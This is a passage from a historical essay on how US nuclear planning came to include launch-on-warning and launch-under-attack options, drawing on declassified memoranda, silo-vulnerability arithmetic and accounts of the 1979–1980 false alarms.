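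K. Wayne Smith, who ran programme analysis for the National Security Council, doubted that this would be a safe deterrent. He told Kissinger that such a capability might encourage one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis. His objection would apply even if the sensors never gave a false alarm.

Burr thinks that what Brown described already existed, and suggests that Brown did not know it. He relies mainly on Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, who recalled that he "was postured for" launch on warning in the early 1970s and practised it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. Burr also thinks Martin's matter-of-fact tone suggests that a plan already existed.

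Martin's remark is weak evidence, since anyone who knew the flight time of an ICBM could have made the same calculation. Blair's testimony is much stronger, but it concerns what crews trained to do. Crews would have trained in much the same way to turn their keys within minutes of an order whether the president was expected to act on strategic warning, on a satellite report or after the first explosions. So the United States probably had some capability to launch on warning by about 1972. Whether the war plan of that time gave the president a specific option to do so is unknown, and the records that could settle the question are still classified.

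### Keeping Moscow guessing

Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND studied the question again in October 1975. They preferred the phrase "launch under attack assessment" because they wanted the president to have better information than a satellite's first report. They considered requiring confirmed reports of Soviet warheads exploding on American soil before a launch. They supported building the technical capability so that "no adversary would dare assume" it could catch the missiles in their silos.

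Builder and his colleagues nevertheless advised the government not to announce such a policy, which they expected people to oppose as dangerous and unstable. They also thought the survival of the ICBMs was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". In other words, they wanted the capability for its effect on Moscow but did not want the country to rely on it.

President Ford's advisers took a similar line that December. The National Security Council's minutes, *SALT (and Angola)* (1975), record a briefing by William Colby, the director of central intelligence, on how many American silos might survive a Soviet attack in the 1980s. Kissinger objected that the CIA's figures assumed no launch on warning. He added that most submarine missiles and bombers would survive, along with about 150 Minutemen. A Soviet leader who gambled on destroying the silos would be "foolhardy".

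Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that a launch-on-warning posture could be accident-prone. Kissinger did not dispute this. He said the government could adjust its command system to guard against such a launch, but nobody should say so in public. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it had been policy for years to give the Soviet Union no assurances on this point. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, wanted to keep the ambiguity permanently. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw some advantage in appearing "irrational". Only Colby had reservations, saying that it could be a problem.

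Kissinger wanted Soviet planners to worry about launch on warning, but his argument about casualties shows that he thought the United States could retaliate without it. The National Security Archive's summary says he claimed that Minutemen launched on warning could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. But in the minutes, he gives that figure as the casualties the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked Minuteman, and concludes from it that American submarines are a deterrent.

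Nobody at the meeting said whether the war plan included a launch-on-warning option. The State Department's published edition of the National Security Council minutes left the discussion out, evidently because later officials found even this much sensitive.

The Air Force wanted to show that the capability was real. Under Ford, it proposed to fire a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a warning from a DSP satellite. Wallace Henderson, who reviewed the proposal at the Pentagon, broadly favoured it. He thought a test would "add credibility" to official statements that the United States could launch on warning and would calm fears about the silos, but might "revive emotional responses in Congress". Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled the test. His reasons are not on record, but a public demonstration would have reduced the ambiguity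 that Ford's advisers valued.

### The Carter administration's study

President Carter ordered a review of nuclear strategy in 1977 under a directive called PD-18. Part of the review examined how to modernise the ICBM force, and one paper dealt entirely with launch under attack. Russell Murray, the assistant secretary in charge of programme analysis, sent the results to Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, on 26 June 1978 (Murray 1978, *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force*).

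The government has released the study with cuts. According to the National Security Archive, the study appears to have described the US launch-on-warning capability as "operational". Its main argument for launch on warning, which Perez and Brown had already made, was that a credible capability would leave Soviet leaders in "great uncertainty" about the result of a first strike.

The analysts thought much less of launch under attack as something a president might actually do. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass quickly to someone who was properly briefed and likely to survive, which raised constitutional questions. The analysts also objected in principle to requiring a president to decide on retaliation within minutes.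 They concluded that launch under attack was "not a viable alternative" to modernising the missiles.

Their study separates the three conditions more clearly than most earlier papers. The analysts thought the United States could launch on warning and could gain some deterrence from being able to, but should not build a missile force that needed to. Someone at the Pentagon went further, criticising the posture as "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective" in a paper that is still almost entirely classified.

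Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, also had doubts about the time available. In a memorandum to Carter printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy*, he wondered whether "about 5 minutes" would allow Carter and others to follow the required procedures in a depressed-trajectory attack on Washington.

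### How the option got into the plan

Harold Brown went ahead despite these objections. In *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*, Brown (1978) sent Carter the results of the targeting study Sloss had directed and listed the work the Defense Department meant to begin promptly, including a launch-under-attack option for the land-based missiles. Brown explained that these missiles would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and remain so for years, even if the government moved quickly to base them more safely.

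Brown gave Carter the condition of the silos as the reason for a new option and did not mention satellites. In 1971 he had argued that a capability to launch on unambiguous warning would deter an attack, and by 1978 he could take the warning for granted. This counts against the view that better warning caused the change, at least at the point where a secretary of defense put the option on his agenda, though better warning may still have made the change possible.

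Sloss' study had repeated the usual objections that launch under attack could start a war by accident and could force the president into a "use or lose" choice when other options were available. It still recommended a specialised option that would use only ICBMs to strike a broad range of nuclear, conventional and command targets while killing as few civilians as possible. Perez had suggested something similar, and the National Security Archive is just as sceptical of Sloss' version, because many Soviet military targets were near cities.

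A follow-up paper on the study's recommendations described launch under attack as an "interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and said it could not replace making the missiles less vulnerable. The option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982, but it was not to enter the war plan until it fitted with the other groups of targets that planners were preparing.

A launch-under-attack option for the Minuteman force entered the American war plan at least a year ahead of schedule. A Strategic Air Command briefing paper of 3 December 1979, by Colonels Kearl and Locke, confirms that the option was in SIOP-5D, the version of the plan that took effect on 1 October 1979. Planners classed it as a Selective Attack Option, meaning that the president could order it without ordering the whole plan. The released papers do not explain why it was added early.

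From that date, the United States had a planned option as well as a capability. The instructions that went with SIOP-5D are still classified, so its definition of the option is not publicly known. Burr notes that the definition might have required confirmation of a nuclear explosion before launch. The Joint Chiefs' dictionary entry, which placed launch "prior to first impact", suggests that it did not, but the war plan may have defined the option differently.

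### Odom's objections

Within a week, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, asked him to get the option withdrawn. Odom had worried about command and control for at least a year. The Office of the Historian traces part of this concern to Nifty Nugget, an October 1978 exercise. Odom's memorandum of 8 October 1979, the White House's *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), is about the American option, although its title sounds Soviet.

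Odom first objected that American sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missile fields had begun. He was even more troubled by the "high probability" that the Soviet Union would attack and disable the warning system. A plan to launch on warning gives the enemy an extra reason to do this, since disabling the sensors would also stop the launch.

Odom then criticized the choice of targets. The option aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional forces, and he could not see what it would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". If he described the targets correctly, planners had moved far from the broad but restrained strike that Sloss' study recommended. "Empty" may have been too strong, because the Soviet Union could have held some missiles back. Some participants in the targeting study also thought silos were worth hitting to stop crews from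 reloading them. But planners choosing targets in advance could not have known which silos would still contain missiles.

His next objection was technical. If the president launched the Minutemen on warning and a few minutes later ordered one of the much larger Major Attack Options, the warheads of the second strike would arrive among the explosions of the first, and blast and radiation would destroy many of them. Planners call this fratricide and avoid it by timing every warhead in a strike to fit with the others, but an improvised first launch would ruin the timing. Using the small option to keep the war limited could therefore weaken the large one.

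Finally, Odom feared a leak. The government's stated policy was to control escalation, and if people learned that it was now planning to launch under attack, he thought they would take this as an admission that the United States had fallen behind in strategic weapons.

The National Security Archive doubts that Odom's memorandum got any further than Brzezinski's desk, and launch on warning remained an option in the war plans. The false alarm of November 1979 came a month after the memorandum. It supported Odom's distrust of the warning system in one respect, but the system's satellites and radars showed that the alarm was false.

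### PD-59, NSDD-13 and a larger option

Carter signed PD-59, his directive on using nuclear weapons, on 25 July 1980, according to the Office of the Historian. It set the aim of ending a nuclear war on terms as favourable as practical, and required forces "capable of fighting successfully". It also called for pre-planned options that would allow launch on warning. The National Security Archive thinks officials probably had a Minuteman-only strike in mind. The war plan already contained such a strike, so the directive gave presidential backing to an option Strategic Air Command had been able to offer for nine months.

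In 1981, Congress faced the question of whether the United States should go further and *rely* on launch on warning. Members were arguing over where to put the MX, a large new missile that would be vulnerable in ordinary silos. The Congressional Research Service (1981) set out nine ways to deal with ICBM survivability, including launch on warning, small submarines, aircraft and missile defence. The launch-on-warning option in SIOP-5D was a stopgap for missiles the country already had. Relying on it instead of protecting the missiles would have given it a much bigger role.

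A Pentagon study from mid-1981 examined an attack in which submarine missiles struck command posts and communications early. It found an "extremely low" probability that the command system could be sure of carrying out a launch under attack, although the 1978 analysts had called the capability operational. The two judgements may not conflict, because the launch option in the war plan could work during an ICBM attack but would probably fail against missiles from submarines close to the coast.

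President Reagan's directive NSDD-13, issued that October, ruled out irrevocable reliance on launch on warning while preserving Soviet uncertainty. It also required the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, since they could be recalled and missiles could not. The planning board had drawn the same distinction in 1960. Read literally, the directive seems to discourage launching ICBMs on warning, but it did not remove launch under attack from the war plan.

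The launch-under-attack option grew during the 1980s. Brown and others had first wanted a strike by ICBMs alone, but Strategic Air Command later convinced him that the war plan's objectives required a larger attack that included bombers and submarine missiles. Launch under attack therefore became a Major Attack Option. The Archive, drawing on Blair's research, also reports that American planners in these years gave less weight to confirming that nuclear explosions had taken place.

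Strategic Air Command wanted the larger strike because it had a long list of targets to destroy, many of them urgent. Vulnerable silos cannot explain the expansion, since a missile on a submarine at sea is in no danger from an attack on the Minuteman fields and can wait for days. The option that Brown had presented to Carter as a way to cope with exposed missiles had become a way to carry out the war plan quickly. A president who used it would be ordering a larger strike than the limited reply Perez had imagined, and would have no more time to choose.

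### American policy since the Cold War

The Minuteman force kept the same alert status after the Cold War ended. As a candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch quickly an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and warned that high alert could lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch. Burr points out that since 1996 Congress had barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert, so Bush could not have done it alone. Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller role in nuclear planning. Neither president changed the quick-reaction posture, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

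The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, said that the United States keeps the capability to launch nuclear forces during an attack but does not rely on it for a credible response, because its forces can withstand a first strike. The review is plainer than Reagan's directive, which was secret and meant to keep Soviet planners uncertain, but its position on reliance is much the same. The launch-under-attack options in the current war plan, and how officers would present them to a president, are classified, as they were in 1979.

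## Why did the United States not simply plan to ride out an attack?

Throughout the 1960s and 1970s the United States had enough weapons to absorb a Soviet attack and still retaliate. In 1980 it had about 1,000 land-based missiles, 650 missiles on submarines and 350 B-52 bombers, according to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a public defence of the Pentagon's plans for the MX missile. The Department expected the land-based missiles to become vulnerable within a few years, but argued that the country would not, because the submarines and bombers could still strike back.

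Fear of being completely disarmed therefore can't explain the interest in launching early. Planners had given the land-based missiles a job that required an early launch, and from about 1970 they expected to lose most of those missiles if they waited. Both of these narrower reasons could have produced a launch-on-warning option whether or not the sensors improved, so they are the main alternatives to the claim that better warning caused the change.

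### Targets that would not wait

Burr traces the concern with "time-urgent" targets to the early 1950s, well before the first BMEWS radar. Soon after the Soviet Union began producing nuclear weapons, American planners gave priority to its nuclear plants and bombers.

By 1964 the Air Force was using the target list to argue for a larger Minuteman force. Zuckert's 600 urgent targets needed an average of 1.67 missiles each, because some missiles would fail. That came to about 1,000 missiles, the entire force McNamara was willing to buy. Zuckert asked for 1,200 because reconnaissance satellites were expected to find more targets, but McNamara held to 1,000. In any case, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) would soon let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target.

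A force this tightly matched to its targets would have too few missiles left to hit them all if it rode out an attack. Burr writes that military planners found absorbing a first strike and then retaliating "wholly unacceptable". They would have preferred pre-emption, but it depended on strategic warning that they were unlikely to get. Kennedy also concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us" after hearing at a September 1963 briefing that the United States could suffer 30 million casualties. Launching on tactical warning was the next best option for planners who wanted to hit Soviet forces on the ground. Burr was writing in 2001, when most of the military's records were still closed, so his account of what commanders wanted is partly inference.

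The physicist Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, argued in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* that fast retaliation would not have achieved much. If the Soviet Union had struck first, he said, it would have put its remaining missiles on launch under attack. An American ICBM takes thirty minutes to arrive and a submarine missile perhaps ten or fifteen, so the Soviet Union would have launched those missiles before either could reach them.

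OTA was more favourable to a quick reply. It could think of no important targets that would appear only later in a war, and it thought a prompt strike after a surprise attack might catch other Soviet forces before they dispersed. Speed might therefore help against bombers and troops but not against missiles whose crews were ready to fire. According to the Pentagon's own targeting review under Sloss, the ICBM target set was "not in itself planned to meet any specific objective".

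These criticisms make the target list a poor justification for launching early, but the list could still have helped lead the United States to plan for it. The growth of the early-launch option in the 1980s is hard to explain without the list.

### Missiles that could leave in time

The early liquid-fuelled ICBMs could take up to fifteen minutes to react, which was all the warning BMEWS guaranteed. Builder and his colleagues at RAND estimated in 1975 that Minutemen would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

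These figures give a rough estimate of how much decision time the missile and the satellite each added. With fifteen minutes of radar warning, a slow missile leaves no time to assess the attack and decide, while Minuteman leaves about eight minutes. Minuteman therefore provided some decision time before the first DSP satellite flew, and satellite warning of about twenty-eight minutes increased it to about twenty-one minutes.

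Even without a launch-on-warning policy, the Air Force had reason to want a missile that could launch in seconds, because it would be just as useful for pre-emption. During the Cuban missile crisis, Zuckert told Kennedy that "unusual safety conditions" on the first Minutemen meant it would take hours to launch them. According to the National Security Archive, crews could have launched them immediately. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that Air Force and contractor staff had improvised safety procedures. The military had a fast-launching missile before anyone had settled how to use it.

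### The arithmetic of silo survival

McNamara had expected hardened silos to protect the missiles. Whether they would depended on how close a warhead landed. Analysts measure accuracy by the **circular error probable** (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The **lethal radius** is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and it grows with the power of the warhead and shrinks as the silo gets stronger. If a warhead arrives and explodes, its chance of destroying the silo is

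**single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)**

When the two distances are equal, the formula gives one half, as the definition of CEP requires. Accuracy matters a great deal because the formula squares the ratio of the distances, so halving the CEP quadruples the exponent. To get the same gain from a bigger bomb, an attacker would need about eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield.

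Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of arriving and working, and the lethal radius is 300 metres. A silo survives only if both warheads fail to destroy it, so the expected number of survivors is

**1,000 × (1 − 0.8 × single-shot kill probability)²**

| CEP | Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|
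| 500 m | 22% | about 678 |
| 250 m | 63% | about 245 |
| 125 m | 98% | about 46 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any Soviet missile. Two-thirds of the silos survive the least accurate attack, and fewer than one in twenty survive the most accurate. Further improvements in accuracy would hardly matter, because even with perfect aim, about forty silos would survive when both warheads sent at them failed.

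Stronger silos help, but an attacker can overcome them with more accurate missiles. At a CEP of 250 metres, hardening that cuts the lethal radius from 300 metres to 200 raises the number of surviving silos from 245 to about 509. If the attacker then halves the CEP, only about 113 survive.

MIRVs reduced the number of missiles needed for such an attack. A missile with ten accurate warheads could attack five silos with two warheads each, so 200 missiles could attack all 1,000. The Congressional Research Service (1981) counted more than four Soviet ICBM warheads for every American silo. Putting several warheads on American missiles also made each silo a better target. An interviewee on WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, called this "self-induced vulnerability" because two Soviet warheads could destroy a Minuteman carrying three warheads, or would have been able to destroy an MX carrying ten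 if it were based in a silo. He also complained that Nitze's charts of such an exchange left out some 600 American submarine missiles.

The formula assumes that each warhead's chance of destroying its target is independent of the others. In a real attack, the first warhead's explosion could destroy or deflect the second, and a guidance fault could make a whole class of missiles miss in the same direction. No country had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, so Soviet planners would have had to trust a calculation based on tests of a few. If they believed their CEP was 125 metres and it was actually 250, they would face about five times as many surviving missiles as they expected. Doubts about silo vulnerability were common enough that one of the nine proposals the Congressional Research Service put before Congress in 1981 was to recognise that the ICBMs were not vulnerable.

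### When would the danger arrive?

American officials worried about future threats to their missile silos long before they thought the silos were vulnerable. The Department of Defense dates its search for a safer way to base missiles to the mid-1960s. The first serious alarm was over the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile that the Department believed was aimed at the underground centres from which crews launched the Minutemen. There were only about a hundred of these centres, so attacking them would have taken far fewer warheads than attacking the silos.

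In October 1970, Nitze feared that the Soviet Union would put MIRVs on the SS-9 even if the arms talks succeeded. He told Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, that the United States would then have to build a first-strike capability of its own, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". Nitze thought launch on warning had always been against American policy, but he also thought Washington could "be forced" into it if Minuteman seemed even theoretically vulnerable. He did not mention better warning as a reason to adopt it.

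At a meeting of the National Security Council's Defense Program Review Committee on 17 March 1971, chaired by Kissinger, the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union could eventually threaten Minuteman but disagreed about when. The Defense Department, assuming the worst case, expected this by the mid-1970s. The "intelligence community", which the National Security Archive takes to mean the CIA, expected it later in the decade at the earliest, depending on when the SS-9 received accurate MIRVs.

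The intelligence agencies were closer. In his annual report for fiscal 1981, quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980), Harold Brown still predicted that most Minuteman and Titan silos would be at risk "within a year or two". So when the DSP satellites began operating in 1971, officials were worried about a future threat. That weakens the simple explanation that Soviet missile accuracy forced the change, though planners have to act on forecasts because a new missile system takes years to build.

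Some participants in the 1971 meeting worried less about how many missiles would survive an attack than about how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they expected to lose many of them. The National Security Archive suggests that those leaders might have raised alert levels so they could launch Minuteman on warning, and that this could have alarmed the Kremlin.

Builder and his colleagues thought in 1975 that people exaggerated the risk of a Soviet attack on the silos. They were interested in Minuteman mainly for limited strikes and attacks on military forces, and they saw no good way to ensure the missiles would survive. They also thought a credible threat to launch under attack would need targets other than empty silos. According to Odom, the 1979 option only partly met that condition, because it targeted some conventional forces as well as the empty silos.

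### Fragile command posts

A submarine at sea may be safe, but its crew still needs an order to retaliate from someone who has survived the attack. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, an outside review of the Pentagon, warned that until nuclear explosions were confirmed, a president might not be able to tell whether an attack was under way or whether retaliation was justified. David Packard, who left his post as deputy secretary of defense soon afterwards, feared that the United States "might not be able to respond at all" to a surprise attack because its control over its forces was so weak.

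If command posts are likely to be destroyed early, a president has a reason to order retaliation while orders can still get through, even if every missile is safe. This may be the best argument against riding out an attack, but it plays a small part in the released papers. Officials more often treated the command system's vulnerability as a reason to doubt that an early launch would work. The Pentagon's 1981 study found that attacks on the command system might begin only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile appeared above the water. No available procedure would have let officials assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

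The same weakness therefore damaged both plans, and a stronger command system was the better remedy. A command system that can survive an attack helps a president who waits at least as much as one who launches early. The United States had aircraft that could launch Minuteman missiles if the underground centres were destroyed, and rockets that could broadcast orders to the forces. The Reagan administration spent heavily to improve communications, partly because of the 1981 findings.

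### Why the other remedies were slow

The Department of Defense's 1980 catalogue described thirty ways to base ICBMs, including on airships, in orbit and at the bottom of pools of water. OTA narrowed a similar list to five that seemed feasible for the MX. It estimated their costs in 1980 dollars, mostly assuming that 100 missiles had to survive.

| Remedy | How it would save the missiles | OTA's cost estimate | Main drawback |
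|---|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles moved among 4,600 shelters | Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit | $43.5 billion | More Soviet warheads could overwhelm it |
| Shelters with a missile defence | The attacker would need two warheads for each shelter | $10–15 billion more | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences stood in the way |
| Small submarines | The missiles would be hidden at sea | About $40 billion | First deployment unlikely before 1990 |
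| Large aircraft | The aircraft would take off on warning | About $40 billion | The aircraft would need somewhere to refuel within hours |
| Launch under attack | The missiles would leave before the warheads arrived | Perhaps $20 billion less than the others | The president would have minutes to decide |

President Carter chose the shelters in 1979. Each of the 200 missiles would have 23 shelters, and trucks would move it and 22 decoys among them so that Soviet satellites could not tell which shelter held the missile. The plan depended on the Soviet Union not building too many warheads. OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 available to attack the shelters by 1990. If each had an 85 percent chance of destroying its shelter, only about 17 missiles would survive. For 100 to survive, the United States would need about 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters, and it would have to commit to that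 larger number before it knew what the Soviet Union was building.

Missiles buried deep enough to survive an attack would have taken several days to launch after the order. Another idea was to bury nuclear weapons in the missile fields and explode them as the attack arrived, so that the dust would destroy the first wave of warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this "dust defense" could give the government tens of minutes more before it had to launch.

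Brown expected the silos to be at risk early in the 1980s, but none of the five remedies could have protected a substantial number of MX missiles much before the end of the decade. An option to launch the existing Minutemen under attack required no new missiles or shelters, so it was available and cheap. This explains why Pentagon officials called it an interim measure, and why such an option entered the war plan in 1979 even though its supporters preferred something safer.

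The cheapest alternative was to accept that the silos were vulnerable and rely on submarines and bombers. The Department of Defense objected that this would make the United States look unwilling to respond to a threat, and would let the Soviet Union concentrate on finding ways to defeat the remaining forces. The second objection had some substance. The Congressional Research Service noted that new multiple-warhead Soviet submarine missiles could attack the bombers' dispersal airfields and escape routes. OTA could find no technology likely to expose American submarines but was reluctant to put most of the country's warheads at sea. These were reasons to keep three kinds of force, but they did not show that the United States would be unable to retaliate if it waited.

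### The public argument

Launch under attack became a public issue in the late 1970s. Garwin supported having the capability and, according to the National Security Archive's summary, argued in *International Security* that it would strengthen deterrence. Perez and Brown had made the same argument in private. If the capability deterred an attack on the silos, the United States would also not need to spend $40 billion on shelters. Garwin was open to alternatives to silos, and he and the physicist Sidney Drell had also designed a scheme for putting the MX on small submarines.

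Fred Iklé, who had raised the danger of accidents at President Ford's meeting in 1975, attacked launch on warning in "The Growing Risk of War by Accident", a *Washington Post* article published in June 1980, the month when computer faults caused new false alarms. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had made a broader objection in 1969. He considered launch on warning technically workable, according to the magazine *Science for the People*, but he worried about how it would respond to a small or accidental Soviet attack as well as to a false alarm. Perfect sensors would not remove the danger in the case of a small or accidental attack, because the missiles they detected would be real.

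John Steinbruner, a Brookings Institution scholar who studied the vulnerability of nuclear command, published a critical article in *Scientific American* in 1984. Bruce Blair became the most persistent critic. He argued that with the Minutemen on high alert, a failure in the warning system could lead to an accidental launch. He also wrote a study of command and launch on warning for OTA. The Pentagon classified it so highly that, according to a 1986 newspaper report, he could not see it. The National Security Archive has been unable to find a copy.

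The two sides could agree on most of the facts about sensors and missiles, but they differed over whether a government can keep the ability to launch early without coming to depend on it. Garwin's case is strongest if early launch remains only a possibility that Soviet planners have to consider. His critics worried about what would happen once crews had trained for it, planners had assigned targets and an officer was on the telephone asking the president for a decision. The 1979 option and its later expansion favour the critics on this point, because what officials had defended as a deterrent became a routine part of the war plan.

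The Pentagon disliked depending on warning. Its 1980 catalogue objected to schemes for scattering missiles on warning, because a false alarm could expose them and a failed alarm would leave them as "sitting ducks". The same objections apply with more force to launching missiles on warning. The Pentagon also stated that its existing ICBM force did not depend on warning, although the war plan had contained a launch-under-attack option for more than a year. Both could be true if the option only supplemented riding out an attack.

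### What would have happened without the satellites?

The pressure to launch early came before the DSP satellites and did not depend on them. If they had failed, as MIDAS first did, the United States would still have had fast missiles, urgent targets and increasingly vulnerable silos. In 1967 Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's senior analysts, listed American "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things Soviet planners had to worry about, and a year later Strategic Air Command favoured firing on warning.

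The satellites mattered more to whether political leaders would accept launch on warning. Brown wanted "unambiguous" warning, Perez based his paper on the new sensors, and Strategic Air Command planners in 1968 expected such systems to weaken the political objections. With BMEWS alone, a president might have had about eight minutes to judge a warning from radars that produced 40 to 50 false warnings a year. Brown would probably not have recommended a formal option to Carter on that basis.

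Waiting for explosions might have been a substitute in some attacks. OTA pointed out that warheads from submarines could land well before Soviet ICBMs reached the silos, so sensors that detected nuclear explosions could confirm the attack in time. That would not help if the Soviet Union fired only at the silos, because the first explosions would destroy the missiles inside them. The government could also have bought other sensors, such as the infrared telescopes OTA described, carried on aircraft and on rockets launched after an alarm. Fear for the silos would have given Congress a reason to pay for them.

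McNamara refused to deploy MIDAS in 1962, partly because he trusted hardened silos to protect the missiles. His decision is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when missiles seem safe, and it suggests that vulnerable missiles create demand for warning as much as warning creates demand for early launch.

Without DSP, the United States would probably still have trained its crews to launch within minutes. But it probably would have either waited until after 1979 to add a planned option for launching before the first explosion, or required confirmation of a nuclear explosion before launching. Better warning removed the objection that had most restrained the wish to launch early, though it did not create that wish.

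## Did the extra minutes reach the president?

Satellites could detect a Soviet ICBM launch about thirteen minutes before the radars did. How many of those minutes a president would have had to think depended partly on how long crews needed to fire their missiles.

### The launch drill

McDonnell Douglas' analysts timed the drill in their 1971 study and found it slower than they had expected. After the president decided, staff needed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the launch command. Crews then needed eleven more to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it, according to excerpts published by the National Security Archive. The analysts called this second delay "the most important and the most surprising". Together the two steps took fifteen minutes, all the warning BMEWS guaranteed. If satellites gave thirty minutes, fifteen would remain to assess the attack, hold a conference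 and decide.

The crews' part had once taken six minutes, but Air Force doctrine extended it to eleven so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. This is the clearest case in the released papers of a procedure using up warning time.

It may not have used up the extra minutes from the satellites, however. Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, told the Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that launching took three minutes at most. He thought eleven minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s but not afterwards. If so, the Air Force used the slow drill when it had only radar warning and dropped it at about the time the satellites arrived. Blair was speaking from memory more than forty years later, but RAND's 1975 estimate supports him. RAND estimated that the Minutemen would be at high altitude seven minutes after the president's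 decision, too soon for an eleven-minute crew drill.

The table compares the three estimates, assuming 28 minutes of satellite warning. It adds McDonnell Douglas' 150 seconds for the missile to climb to safety; RAND's figure already includes the climb.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes from decision to safety | Minutes left with 15 of radar warning | Minutes left with 28 of satellite warning |
|---|---|---|---|
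| McDonnell Douglas: 4 to transmit, 11 for crews, 2.5 to climb | 17.5 | −2.5 | 10.5 |
| The same, with Blair's 3 minutes for crews | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| RAND | 7 | 8 | 21 |

The satellites add thirteen minutes in every row. The faster drill adds almost as much, ten and a half minutes from the first row to the last. Strategic Air Command's planners wanted shorter checklists in 1968 so that they could fire on warning, but a drill shortened for that reason would also have given the president more time. These figures are all for an ICBM attack, and they leave out the time needed to check whether the warning was true.

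### When the first missiles come from submarines

In 1981 the Pentagon found that submarine missiles might leave the command system only three and a half minutes. According to the National Security Archive, the scenario assumed that American forces were already on high alert. McDonnell Douglas' four minutes for transmission would have exceeded those three and a half minutes, even without the time needed to assess the warning and speak to the president. Minuteman crews might have been ready to fire, with their missiles intact, but received no order.

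Better detection could not do much about this. A satellite that took ninety seconds to detect the launch would leave two minutes.

The Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He found it "chilling" to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

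Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into an emergency call. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, so he held off. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Odom could have put Carter on the line instantly, but he thought the data were too uncertain for anyone to base a confident decision on them. Reaching the president quickly would have achieved little unless better evidence soon followed. Five days later Odom wrote the memorandum asking Brzezinski to have launch under attack removed from the war plan.

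### Who heard about a warning

Most warnings never got as far as Odom. After the false alarms of June 1980, two senators investigated the warning system. Their report, Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers at the command posts began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, included the president.

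Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, many of them because something on the ground or in the atmosphere looked like a rocket in infrared. They held 147 more about detections that could have threatened North America. In the same period there were four threat assessment conferences, and no one had ever called a missile attack conference.

In practice, then, the first minutes of warning went to officers whose job was to keep false alarms away from the president. This could take seven minutes, as it did in a conference on 21 June 1978 that ran from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*). The conference ended when NORAD found a computer error in the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which Frank Perez had expected to give "absolute certainty" about an attack. From the start, Odom thought a real attack very unlikely because this radar came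 near the end of the warning sequence, and presumably the earlier sensors had detected nothing.

In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four submarine missiles that Soviet forces had fired from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, which the officers needed to establish where the missiles were going.

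### 9 November 1979

The alarm that looked most serious came a month after Odom's telephone call. Harold Brown explained it to Carter in a secret memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

The false alarm began when a test attack scenario got into NORAD's live warning display by accident. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they started the procedures for a mass missile raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

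Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had noticed details that could not occur in a real mass attack, because some of the sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The DSP satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

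The conference judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes. Nobody called a missile attack conference, so Carter did not have to decide anything. Air defence fighters had taken off, as had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war.

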